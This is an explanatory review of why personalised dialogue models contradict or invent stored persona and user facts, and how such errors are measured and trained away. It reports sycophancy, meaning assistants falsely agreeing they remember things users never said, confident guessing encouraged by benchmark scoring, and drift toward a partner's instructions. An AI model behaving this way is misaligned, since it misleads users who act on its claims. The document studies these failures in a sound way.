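# Persona inconsistency and hallucination in personalised dialogue models: causes, measurement and preference optimisation

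## Stored facts in dialogue models and the ways they go wrong

A personalised dialogue model is a language model that converses using stored facts about a character it plays or about its user. The character might be a companion chatbot with a job and a family, while the facts about a user might include a diet and travel plans that an assistant carries over from one chat to the next. Research on the character version took its present form in 2018, and the user version reached ChatGPT in 2024. In both versions, replies sometimes contradict the stored facts and sometimes include made-up details about the character or user that were never stored.

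A persona is the stored description of the character the model plays, usually a few sentences long. User memory is the facts about a user that a system keeps from earlier conversations and adds to the model's input in later ones. But some papers on memory use "persona" for a profile of the user, and some papers on role-play use "user" for the character the model plays.

### Where the facts sit

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, which ordinary use does not change. Its context is the text it processes before producing each reply. Personalisation mostly works through the context. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows the simplest version, in which the persona sentences are added to the front of the incoming message and the model processes the combined text, so different sentences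 produce a different persona with the same weights.

User memory takes more steps, because a person or program must first record the facts. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into four operations. When a user mentions a promotion, for example, the memory system extracts a short plain-text entry with the new job title, then replaces the old title. When a later question touches on work, the system retrieves the entry and includes it in the prompt, and the model replies. Developers keep these facts outside the weights because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a text entry is easy to edit, whereas nobody can look up, correct or delete a single fact inside a trained model.

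Commercial assistants follow this pattern with variations. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, kept a list of saved notes and depended on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats, and its *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that relevant material from old conversations may then be added to new ones, much as a user's standing instructions are. Claude keeps short files sorted by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* notes that a user who corrects a company's name in one file corrects it for every later conversation. A mistake in a file must carry over in the same way.

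The memory feature does not depend on changing the model's weights, but chats and memories may still affect them through later training of a shared model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it.

With this many steps, a wrong reply can have several origins, and an evaluator who sees only the final answer cannot tell which step failed. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user says they no longer dislike parrots and are now fascinated by them, but the system stores the entry "Dislikes parrots". In another, the user's health has worsened to "Poor" but the stored entry is still "Good". A model that repeats either entry will be consistent with its memory but wrong about the user. In a third, the user has just become a Senior Researcher, but when asked for the job title, the system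 answers "Lead Research Scientist".

### PersonaChat

Most research on personas relies on one dataset, PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built with paid crowdworkers for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Earlier work had represented each speaker as a learned vector, a list of numbers that people can't interpret. Zhang and colleagues wanted explicit text instead, so they had the workers write 1,155 personas, each with about five sentences of at most 15 words. The sample persona is a vegetarian swimmer who likes Maroon 5, has a father who used to work for Ford, and recently started a job in advertising design.

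A second group of workers rewrote the sentences so that models could not rely on matching words. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which has a different meaning but could be true of the same person. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to get to know each other by chatting. In an early trial, people talked too much about their own character, so the researchers told workers to ask questions as well as answer them. The software also rejected messages that copied persona lines. The workers produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances.

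These choices limit what a model can learn from the data. Every conversation is a first meeting between strangers, with messages of at most 15 words and a required minimum of only six to eight turns each, so nobody has to stay consistent for long. The workers also invent details that their personas don't include, and a model trained on these conversations learns to do the same. In the published sample dialogue, one persona includes the line "I have four children", and the worker playing it adds that they range in age from 10 to 21. Her partner volunteers that he has no children, which is also not in his persona.

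The 2018 models used their stored persona facts badly. One had the persona line "I have two cats" and opened with "I do not have pets". That model ranked replies from the training dialogues and picked one, so a worker had typed the sentence in another conversation, presumably while playing a character without pets. Another model, which composed its own replies, had a persona that loves reading travel books and turned this into "I am a great author".

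Crowdworkers also rated their chat partners for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Human partners averaged 4.36, while the best ranking model scored 3.44 with its persona and 3.36 without. With about 100 dialogues per model and standard deviations around 1.3, the difference between the model's two scores is too small to mean much. The persona did make the model easier to recognise. Raters shown two profiles picked the right one 81% of the time with the persona, against 59% without. The model was therefore using the stored facts in conversation, but it is much less clear from these ratings whether they made the character more consistent.

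### One question, five replies

An invented example helps to distinguish the failures. A character's persona has four lines: *I am a nurse and I work nights. I have two brothers. I do not eat meat. I play the cello.* The other speaker asks whether the character has any siblings.

| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Yes, two brothers." | Consistent |
| "No, I'm an only child." | Contradiction |
| "Two brothers. The older one is a pilot." | Hallucination |
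| "Oh, families! Tell me about yours." | Omission (an evasive reply) |
| "Two brothers! I'm a nurse on nights, I don't eat meat, and I play the cello." | Over-use |

A contradiction is a reply that cannot be true together with a stored fact or something the model produced earlier in the conversation. Spotting one often takes a small inference. *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the persona mentions a husband who teaches middle school, but the model says it is still single when asked whether it is married. Recognising this contradiction requires inferring from the mention of a husband that the persona is married.

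Hallucination here means a statement about the persona or the user that nothing stored or said supports, though elsewhere the word usually covers false claims about the world in general. By this definition, the only-child reply is both a contradiction and a hallucination, while the pilot brother is only a hallucination. It is debatable whether the pilot is an error at all. A four-sentence persona cannot sustain a conversation, and the PersonaChat worker who made up her children's ages was playing her part well. For a fictional character, an invented detail mainly becomes a problem if the model later contradicts it, for example by making the brother a teacher twenty turns on. Designers who want lively characters will accept invented details, but those who have to stand behind every stated fact will not.

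The evasive reply contains nothing false, but it is flawed because it leaves out a stored fact that bears directly on the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, treat this as a central weakness of ordinary training, because the resulting models neglect the persona and produce generic replies.

The last reply shows the opposite fault, over-use of the persona, although every statement in it is true. Usually only one persona line, if any, is relevant to the current exchange. Hong and colleagues found that their data encouraged over-use. They extracted personas automatically from Reddit comments, so a character had a persona only if a comment had revealed one, and the data paired personas with replies that used them. A model could learn from this to bring up the persona whenever it had one. They addressed this by mixing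 in unrelated persona facts, so that the model had to pick out the relevant ones.

For user memory, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem over-personalisation and divides it into three kinds: using personal details where the question does not call for them, repeating the same memories across different questions, and sycophancy, meaning too much deference to the user. Some of the sycophancy cases belong under hallucination instead, namely those where a user refers to something they never told the assistant and the assistant agrees that it remembers.

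Persona drift is a growing departure from the persona, or from established facts about the user, as a conversation goes on. For example, the nurse might mention two brothers at the start, one brother after an hour, and a lonely childhood without siblings by the end of the evening. A model that contradicts its persona at a constant rate of one reply in twenty will accumulate errors in a long chat, but it is not drifting because the rate does not increase. To detect drift, a study has to compare early turns with late ones, which is difficult with PersonaChat because its conversations are brief first meetings.

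### Errors about the character and errors about the user

The nurse is fictional, so the only facts about her siblings are those in the four lines of her persona and whatever the conversation has added. An error about them makes the conversation less coherent and tries the other speaker's patience, but it will not lead anyone to take the wrong medicine. Such errors can matter more in companionship or counselling, where the relationship is the purpose of the conversation.

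A fact about a user is true or false in the world, and users act on the replies. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a note about its user's tree-nut allergy. The system answers correctly when asked about allergies, but when asked for a macaron recipe, it gives one with almond flour. The failure occurs in retrieval, where the system compares the new question with the stored notes and passes the most similar ones to the model. A macaron request does not resemble an allergy note, so the model never receives the note, although it has the knowledge that macarons contain almonds.

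Li and colleagues built 125 tasks of this type. Six memory systems applied the stored fact in at most 14.4% of them, while a model given the fact directly in its context applied it in 84.0%. The researchers had removed tasks where the question resembled the note, so these results can't be used to estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. They do show that asking an assistant what it remembers is a poor test of whether the memory will affect its advice.

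*MedMemoryBench* (2026) includes medical queries that a system can answer safely only if it applies what it has stored about the patient. Otherwise, it may miss a contraindication or adjust a dosage wrongly. One memory system, Letta, correctly answered 78.6% of the queries about over-the-counter medicines and 70.6% of those where the danger was a delayed response to an emergency. These percentages are rough because the evaluation covered five patient samples.

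Unlike a fixed persona, facts about users also go out of date. In one example from OpenAI, a user asks for take-out that is still open tonight and gets a list of places in Singapore, because the memory still holds a trip that has ended. Deleting the original chat might not have helped because, according to OpenAI, saved memories are stored separately and can remain after the chat is deleted.

Some gaps in memory are deliberate. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not save health information by default, so its memory will hold a gluten allergy only if the user has switched on sensitive topics. A recipe that ignores an allergy the system never stored is not an omission in the sense used here, though the user may not see the difference.

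### How researchers grade and train replies

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. To check a reply against a persona, a trained NLI classifier compares the reply with each stored line. Song and colleagues count a reply as consistent if it contradicts none of these lines. Four of the five replies about the nurse's brothers would meet this standard, including the one about the pilot.

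A judge model is a language model that grades another model's replies according to written instructions. It can assess qualities that NLI labels don't cover. Hu and colleagues, for example, use one to score whether a reply includes unnecessary personal details. Its verdicts are also model output and can be wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example replies, which it learns to reproduce word by word. For personas, the examples typically come from PersonaChat or a similar dataset. SFT uses only good replies, so the model is never shown a reply like "No, I'm an only child" marked as a mistake.

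Preference learning trains a model on bad replies as well as good ones. Each preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the replies. What the model learns to avoid depends on what is wrong with the rejected reply. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used the human reply from the dataset as the preferred reply and one that their model generated without seeing the persona as the rejected reply. Such pairs penalise replies that ignore the persona, but the rejected reply does not necessarily contradict it.

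## Theories of why models contradict or invent stored facts

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why models contradict or invent stored facts. These mostly concern different steps in producing a reply, so several can be true at once. Training on preference pairs can only correct faults in how the model composes its replies. If the memory system fails to pass the model a record of a user's nut allergy, for example, training on better replies will not supply the missing fact.

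### No special penalty for contradictions

SFT trains a model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in human replies. If the persona mentions two brothers and the human reply in the training data is "Yes, two brothers," training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in that reply. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this leaves models insensitive to contradictions, because they are "never punished for uttering contradictions".

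SFT does lower the probability of contradictions, but it doesn't penalise them more than harmless rewordings. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising "Yes" lowers "No", but it also lowers "Yeah" and "Sure". How much each one falls depends on how probable it was, not on whether it is true of the character. The persona fact is also a small part of what the model is trained to predict. "I have two brothers and we get on well" and "I have two sisters and we get on well" differ in one word out of nine, so a model can predict the other eight perfectly and still get the persona wrong.

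Li and colleagues, who developed the persona-alignment method PAL, attribute generic replies to the same cause. They argue that training on one token at a time favours grammatical sentences that fit the conversation, whether or not they use the persona. This version of the argument predicts that models will omit persona facts more than contradict them.

If the likelihood argument is right, further SFT on persona dialogues should make replies more human-like without making contradictions rare. Shea and Yu cite BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had already fine-tuned on PersonaChat. More fine-tuning on that dataset only caused overfitting, yet human raters found the chatbot less consistent than the first BlenderBot. This comparison is weak evidence because Meta had used PersonaChat for the first BlenderBot too. BlenderBot 3 also had memory and internet-search modules, which Shea and Yu found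 so error-prone that they switched them off.

They came closer to a direct test by adding the missing penalty for contradictions. They assembled about 42,000 replies, each with a reward of +1 if it followed from the persona and −1 if it contradicted it. In one −1 example, the character says "i grew up in a very small town", which seems to conflict with a persona line about being born in London. Both could be true, so the labels are somewhat rough. After training on these rewards, the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 was more consistent in both automatic and human evaluations. So a penalty helps, at least in a model of that size, but this doesn't show that the lack of one caused the original errors, because the same training also gave the model more examples of consistent replies.

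### Invention learned from human replies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats every human reply as a correct answer, even when it contains invented details, such as the children's ages in PersonaChat. On this account, a model should invent facts about as often as the people in its training data do.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked this for three datasets in which people chat about a topic with a short text in front of them. Two linguists labelled samples of 200 replies. They counted as hallucination anything a reader could not infer from the text, including true statements, opinions and personal experiences. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset and had the same linguists label the models' replies. The models were GPT-2, a general language model from 2019; DoHA, which processes the text and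 the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added control tokens that steer it towards supported statements.

| Replies with full or partial hallucination | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The human figures are very high, and the share rose to 74.4% when crowdworkers labelled a larger sample of 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies. But imitation alone can't explain why GPT-2 exceeded its training data by 15 to 19 percentage points. Dziri and colleagues suggest several further causes, including random sampling of words and early mistakes that later words build on, but they did not test them separately. CTRL's one large improvement was on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists judged 42% of its replies there uncooperative,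 mostly because it copied chunks of the text without regard to the conversation.

These models are small by current standards (the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters). The study also did not compare a model trained on the original replies with the same model trained on cleaned ones, which would settle the causal question.

Dziri and colleagues did not audit PersonaChat, and their percentages don't apply to it because the speakers in their datasets had a text to convey, while PersonaChat's workers did not. PersonaChat may still contain at least as much invention, since more than half of the hallucinations in each of the three audited datasets were personal disclosures, which PersonaChat asked its workers to make.

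### Rewards for guessing

Neither account so far explains why a model would invent an answer instead of admitting that it has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training. The theory covers false statements in general, so applying it to stored facts requires some care.

In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors arise here even if the text contains none. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the classifier often mislabels statements, the model must also generate false ones. In the simplest case, without prompts, the bound is:

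error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are miscalibrated at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

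Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of a user's sister is similarly arbitrary. If no memory contains it, the model can guess or say that it doesn't know. The theory fits the nurse's pilot brother less well, because he is fictional and has no true occupation.

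Hallucination is avoidable under this theory. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of human text. Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it, because they give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has a higher expected score, *p*, than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

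They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

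If incentives drive guessing, models with similar knowledge could differ greatly in how often they guess. Results from the benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, fit this. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points.

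Artificial Analysis revised the question set in October, so later figures are not strictly comparable. The revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to refrain from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but still guesses often when it doesn't know the answer. Its net score after subtracting wrong answers is 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right.

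These differences show that guessing is not a fixed property of language models, but they don't directly test the incentive theory because they don't show which change in training reduced it. The benchmark also covers general knowledge, and a model that declines to guess a legal citation might still make up a brother's job. Scoring in persona research can also favour invention. The NLI check passes both the invented pilot brother and an honest "I don't know", so the invention will score higher if human raters prefer lively conversation.

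### Fading attention to the opening prompt

Some failures appear only after many turns of conversation, which suggests that the cause lies in how models process long inputs. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce each token by combining information from the earlier ones. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes, and they add up to one. As a conversation grows, this fixed total is divided between the persona at the top and more and more other text. If the persona's share shrinks and its influence shrinks with it, replies should follow the persona less over time, and raising the share should help.

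*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether models keep following their prompts during a conversation. The researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 Meta model, talk to each other, each with its own opening prompt. The 100 prompts included characters to play, facts to remember and simple rules such as "Always reply in French". To test a given round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds and began to follow its partner's.

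The researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model produced a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention spread evenly over all tokens, the share would instead decline smoothly as the text grew, and a 100-token prompt would receive 50% at 200 tokens and 5% at 2,000. The difference suggests that the other speaker's words matter more than length alone. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified transformer, in which the model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of internal representations that the prompt set up, while another speaker's tokens widen that range. Their published plot covers one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and they acknowledge that it shows only that drift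 and attention decay occur together.

Their intervention is better evidence of a causal link. It raises the prompt's share of attention to a power *k* between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total remains one. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this improved adherence to the prompt but somewhat reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For the same loss of accuracy, it did at least as well overall as repeating the prompt before the user's messages.

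Even so, extra attention to a prompt could make a model follow it more closely whether or not fading attention had caused the problem. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because the attention method did better than repetition in the early turns but worse in the later ones, where decay should matter most.

Later work has confirmed the basic pattern in other models, but it also makes attention decay seem a less complete explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models of several architectures follow instructions less reliably as conversations lengthen, and suggests that sycophancy may add to the problem. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports drift in conversations with no opening prompt, so fading attention to a prompt can't explain it. The researchers had a simulated user talk to each model and tracked how far the model's internal activity moved from that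 of its usual assistant character. It moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, and furthest in those about therapy and philosophy. However, that character came from training, not from stored facts.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter one, did not reliably reset the drift, which suggests that length alone was not diluting the prompt. Context may still have an effect, because a summary can preserve whatever in the conversation caused the drift. The study also had models continue sessions that other models had produced, and it did not test all 23 on their own sessions.

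*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a rival explanation, that models left to talk without a human converge on whichever character their training reinforced most. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) combines the two ideas, proposing that likelihood training favours recent tokens over a distant persona, so replies fall back on the base model's generic patterns. It offers this as an interpretation, not a tested result. The accounts differ on where a drifting model should end up. A pull towards a default character should lead to much the same place from any conversation, but the model in the 2024 experiment picked up its partner's instructions, so the conversation had an influence in at least that case.

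### Erosion of a stored belief

A memory system that revises its entries can lose the stored fact itself, whereas attention decay leaves the stored text intact. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short mathematical argument for how this loss could happen gradually, using a system that keeps a probability for each possible value of a user attribute and adjusts these probabilities after every turn.

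Suppose that the user is a vegetarian and the competing value is "eats meat". Write b_t(v) for the system's belief in value v after turn t, and Δ_t(v) for the strength of the evidence for v in that turn. A system that accepts all evidence at full strength updates its belief as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

b_t(v) ∝ b_{t−1}(v) × exp(Δ_t(v))

The margin M_t is the logarithm of the belief in the true value divided by the belief in the false one. Taking this ratio cancels the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, which leaves:

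M_t = M_{t−1} + X_t, where X_t = Δ_t(true) − Δ_t(false)

After T turns, the margin is therefore M_0 plus the sum of all the X_t. Now suppose that the user's diet never changes, but that a proportion ρ of turns seem to point the other way, for instance because the user wants a steak recipe for a guest. Each of these turns lowers the margin by γ on average. If the remaining turns add nothing on average, the expected change per turn is −ργ, and the bound follows:

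E[M_T] ≤ M_0 − ργT

If M_0 = 3, ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the system initially favours the vegetarian diet at odds of about 20 to 1. One turn in five is misleading and cuts those odds by about 40%, so the margin falls by 0.1 per turn on average. The bound reaches 2 at turn 10 (odds of about 7 to 1), 1 at turn 20 and zero at turn 30, when the two diets are equally likely. After that, the expected margin favours the meat diet, although the user never reported a change.

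The erosion depends on the condition about the remaining turns, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. If those turns support the true value by an average of *a*, the expected change per turn is −ργ + (1 − ρ)*a*. With the same numbers, this is −0.1 + 0.8*a*, so average support of 0.125 from each of them is enough to stop the erosion.

| Expected margin | Other turns add 0 | Other turns add 0.125 | Other turns add 0.2 |
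|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Turn 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Turn 20 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Turn 30 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

By this argument, stored facts that rarely come up are the most at risk. A vegetarian who mostly discusses spreadsheets, for example, will confirm the stored fact less often than one who asks for recipes every day. Refusing all updates would prevent the erosion but would also leave a promoted user's old job title in place. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis "interpretive" and use it to motivate CORE, a method that decides at each turn whether the evidence justifies an update. Many memory systems store text notes rather than probabilities, and in those a single bad update can replace a correct note.

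### What preference training could reach

Preference optimisation is most naturally suited to adding the penalty for contradiction that supervised fine-tuning lacks. For a persona with two brothers, a pair that prefers "Yes, two brothers." to "No, I'm an only child." teaches the model to distinguish a consistent reply from a contradictory one. PAL's pairs do this only when the rejected reply happens to contradict the persona.

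Preference training can reduce invention only if the preferred replies contain none. In PAL, Li and colleagues prefer the human replies, so training also raises the probability of any details that workers invented. Preference pairs could also discourage guessing, for example by ranking "I don't think you've told me your sister's name" above a plausible name. A judge model or rater that favours vivid detail would instead encourage invention. For fictional characters, someone has to decide how much invention is welcome before anyone can label the pairs.

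Preference optimisation can only partly address fading attention. Preference pairs taken from late in long conversations might teach a model to keep using a persona given much earlier, but PersonaChat can't supply them because its conversations are short first meetings. Other remedies change how the system handles context, and the simplest is to repeat the prompt. *Rhea* (2025) keeps instructions in a separate memory so that the growing conversation does not dilute them, and reports that this slowed the loss of adherence.

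Training a model to choose better replies won't recover a fact that was stored incorrectly or that the retrieval step left out. It could do harm, because a model that follows its stored facts more closely will also repeat more of the wrong ones. Training can still help if it covers the decision about what to store, and Zhang and colleagues use PPO for this in CORE.

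## How contradiction and hallucination are measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Any claim that training has made a model more consistent depends on how the researchers counted its errors. Reading every reply by hand is slow, so most studies rely on automatic measures. Most of these measures were built to find contradictions, and they handle invented details haphazardly.

### Choosing from a list of replies

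Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2019), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, measured consistency with a multiple-choice test. Each item has a persona, the conversation so far and 31 candidate replies, all from PersonaChat. One is the reply the crowdworker sent, ten others express the same persona fact, ten contradict it and ten are random. The test has 542 items, according to *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020), so a score of 30% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

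In *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability a model assigns to each of 30 candidate replies, so the model does not have to write its own. They count only the most probable candidate, which they classify as correct, entailing, random or contradicting. A model choosing by chance would pick the correct reply 3% of the time and each of the other types 32% of the time.

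By that standard, the best ranking model from the original PersonaChat study did badly. On items about what the character has, such as pets or siblings, it chose the correct reply 30% of the time, far more often than chance. But it chose a contradicting reply 32.5% of the time, no better than chance. It had apparently learned what kind of reply suited the conversation, but not to check the facts against the persona.

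The test's percentages look more precise than the labels behind them. Crowdworkers reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and software then attached triples to replies, mostly by matching words. Two sentences count as entailing each other if they have the same triple, and as contradicting each other if their triples clash under a set of rules, for instance if they give different jobs, home towns or favourite foods.

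These rules count some statements as contradictory even when both could logically be true. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" are labelled a contradiction because Welleck and colleagues wanted to include any two statements that the same person is unlikely to make. The rules also count two different previous professions as contradictory, though many people have had several. When three crowdworkers checked each of 16,500 test pairs, fewer than two agreed with the label for a quarter of the pairs. That share rose to about a third for contradictions between a reply and a persona line that were created by swapping one value for another. The multiple-choice test uses similar rules to select its contradicting candidates, so it probably penalises some replies that most people would accept.

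The test also assumes that every contradiction lies between two sentences. If the nurse who works nights mentions being on shift all week and then agrees to play the cello at a concert on Thursday evening, the conflict is apparent only when the persona line and the earlier reply are read together. Because people wrote all the candidates, the test doesn't measure what the model itself invents. Nor does it distinguish a random candidate that makes an unsupported claim about the speaker from one that remarks on the weather.

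One comparison with human ratings suggests that the test can exaggerate improvements. Welleck and colleagues trained an NLI classifier on their labelled pairs and used it to rank contradicting candidates lower. On the items about what the character has, contradicting choices fell from 32.5% to 9%. When people chatted with the model, the share of its replies they marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, after adjusting for how harsh each rater was. The classifier had learned from labels that followed much the same rules as the test, which may explain part of the larger gain on the test. The human raters also looked for contradictions with earlier replies, which the classifier didn't check.

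### Adding up the persona lines

The C.score applies NLI to replies that the model composes itself. For a reply *r* and a persona with lines *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is:

C.score(*r*) = NLI(*p*₁, *r*) + NLI(*p*₂, *r*) + … + NLI(*p*ₙ, *r*)

A classifier compares the reply with each persona line and gives +1 if the line entails the reply, 0 if the two are neutral and −1 if they contradict each other. The reply's score is the sum of these values, and studies report the average over all their test replies. A persona with five lines allows scores from −5 to +5, so an average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of replies are consistent.

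The scores below show how the sum behaves for the nurse's persona. They assume a classifier that makes no mistakes about contradictions and credits a persona line whenever the reply restates it.

| Reply to "Do you have any siblings?" | Nurse, nights | Two brothers | No meat | Cello | C.score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, two brothers." | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "No, I'm an only child." | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
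| "No, I'm an only child, but I play the cello and don't eat meat." | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "Oh, families! Tell me about yours." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I grew up by the sea." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two brothers! I'm a nurse on nights, I don't eat meat, and I play the cello." | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |

The childhood by the sea is invented, but it is neutral to every persona line, so it scores the same as the evasive reply. Mentioning persona facts raises the score even when nobody asked about them, so the reply that over-uses them has the highest score in the table. These mentions can also hide an error, because the character who denies having brothers but mentions the cello and the diet scores the same as the one who answers correctly.

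Real classifiers add errors of their own, as an example from Li and colleagues, who developed PAL, illustrates. The character works in healthcare, is five feet tall, has a dog named Pedro, likes muffins and loves film. The other speaker, a vet, has just mentioned living in Florida, where there are lots of doctors. Two annotators rated each reply for persona consistency on a scale from 1 to 3, and they agreed on all four of these:

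| Model | Main content of the reply | C.score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I am in texas. I am a nurse" | −1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with PAL | Loves Florida and has "a dog named pedro" | +1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Works in healthcare, but "more on the administrative side" | +1 | 2 |
| Gemini Flash | Works in healthcare and is "only 5 feet tall" | 0 | 2 |

The paper gives only the totals. The nurse reply's score is presumably −1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0, with the −1 coming from the healthcare line, while the Pedro reply's is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0. But nurses do work in healthcare. The reply adds a detail that the line does not entail, so by the formula it should score 0, and Li and colleagues themselves call it a hallucination. GPT-4o mini's administrative job is an invention of the same kind, yet that reply scores +1 because it also repeats the healthcare line. Gemini Flash restates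 two persona facts and gets nothing for either. (Its reply also contains an unfilled placeholder where the character's area of healthcare should be.)

Strictly speaking, even the Pedro reply should score 0, since having a dog does not entail loving Florida. The score would discourage invention more if the classifier required a persona line to support everything in the reply. In practice, it seems to give credit for a recognisable persona fact, whatever else the reply contains.

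The scores in a Chinese example from the same paper are harder to explain. The character is a voice actor, and the other speaker has said that no job is easy these days. The reply "Yes, it's really not easy" scores −1, while "Yes, work isn't easy, but I think life isn't easy either" scores +1. Neither reply mentions anything in the persona, and both annotators gave both replies the lowest rating.

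Li and colleagues report that their classifiers are 84.1% accurate in English and 82.3% in Chinese. If errors were independent, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy would label all five persona lines correctly for only 42% of replies. The true figure may be higher because many neutral pairs are easy, but the C.score of a single reply is still unreliable. Averaging over the 7,512 replies in the English test set cancels out random errors, but not a consistent tendency to score name-dropping highly.

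The classifier's training data also affects its accuracy. Welleck and colleagues found that one type of classifier was 90% accurate on pairs whose labels people had confirmed, but 47% accurate when trained only on image captions. Their best classifier reached 92%, but failed to detect the contradiction between eating only vegan food and eating ham.

Average C.scores don't always agree with human ratings either. In the PAL experiments, GPT-3.5 scored higher than an untrained Llama 3.1 8B (0.81 against 0.61), but annotators who rated a sample of 100 replies found Llama's more consistent with the persona (2.28 out of 3 against 1.99).

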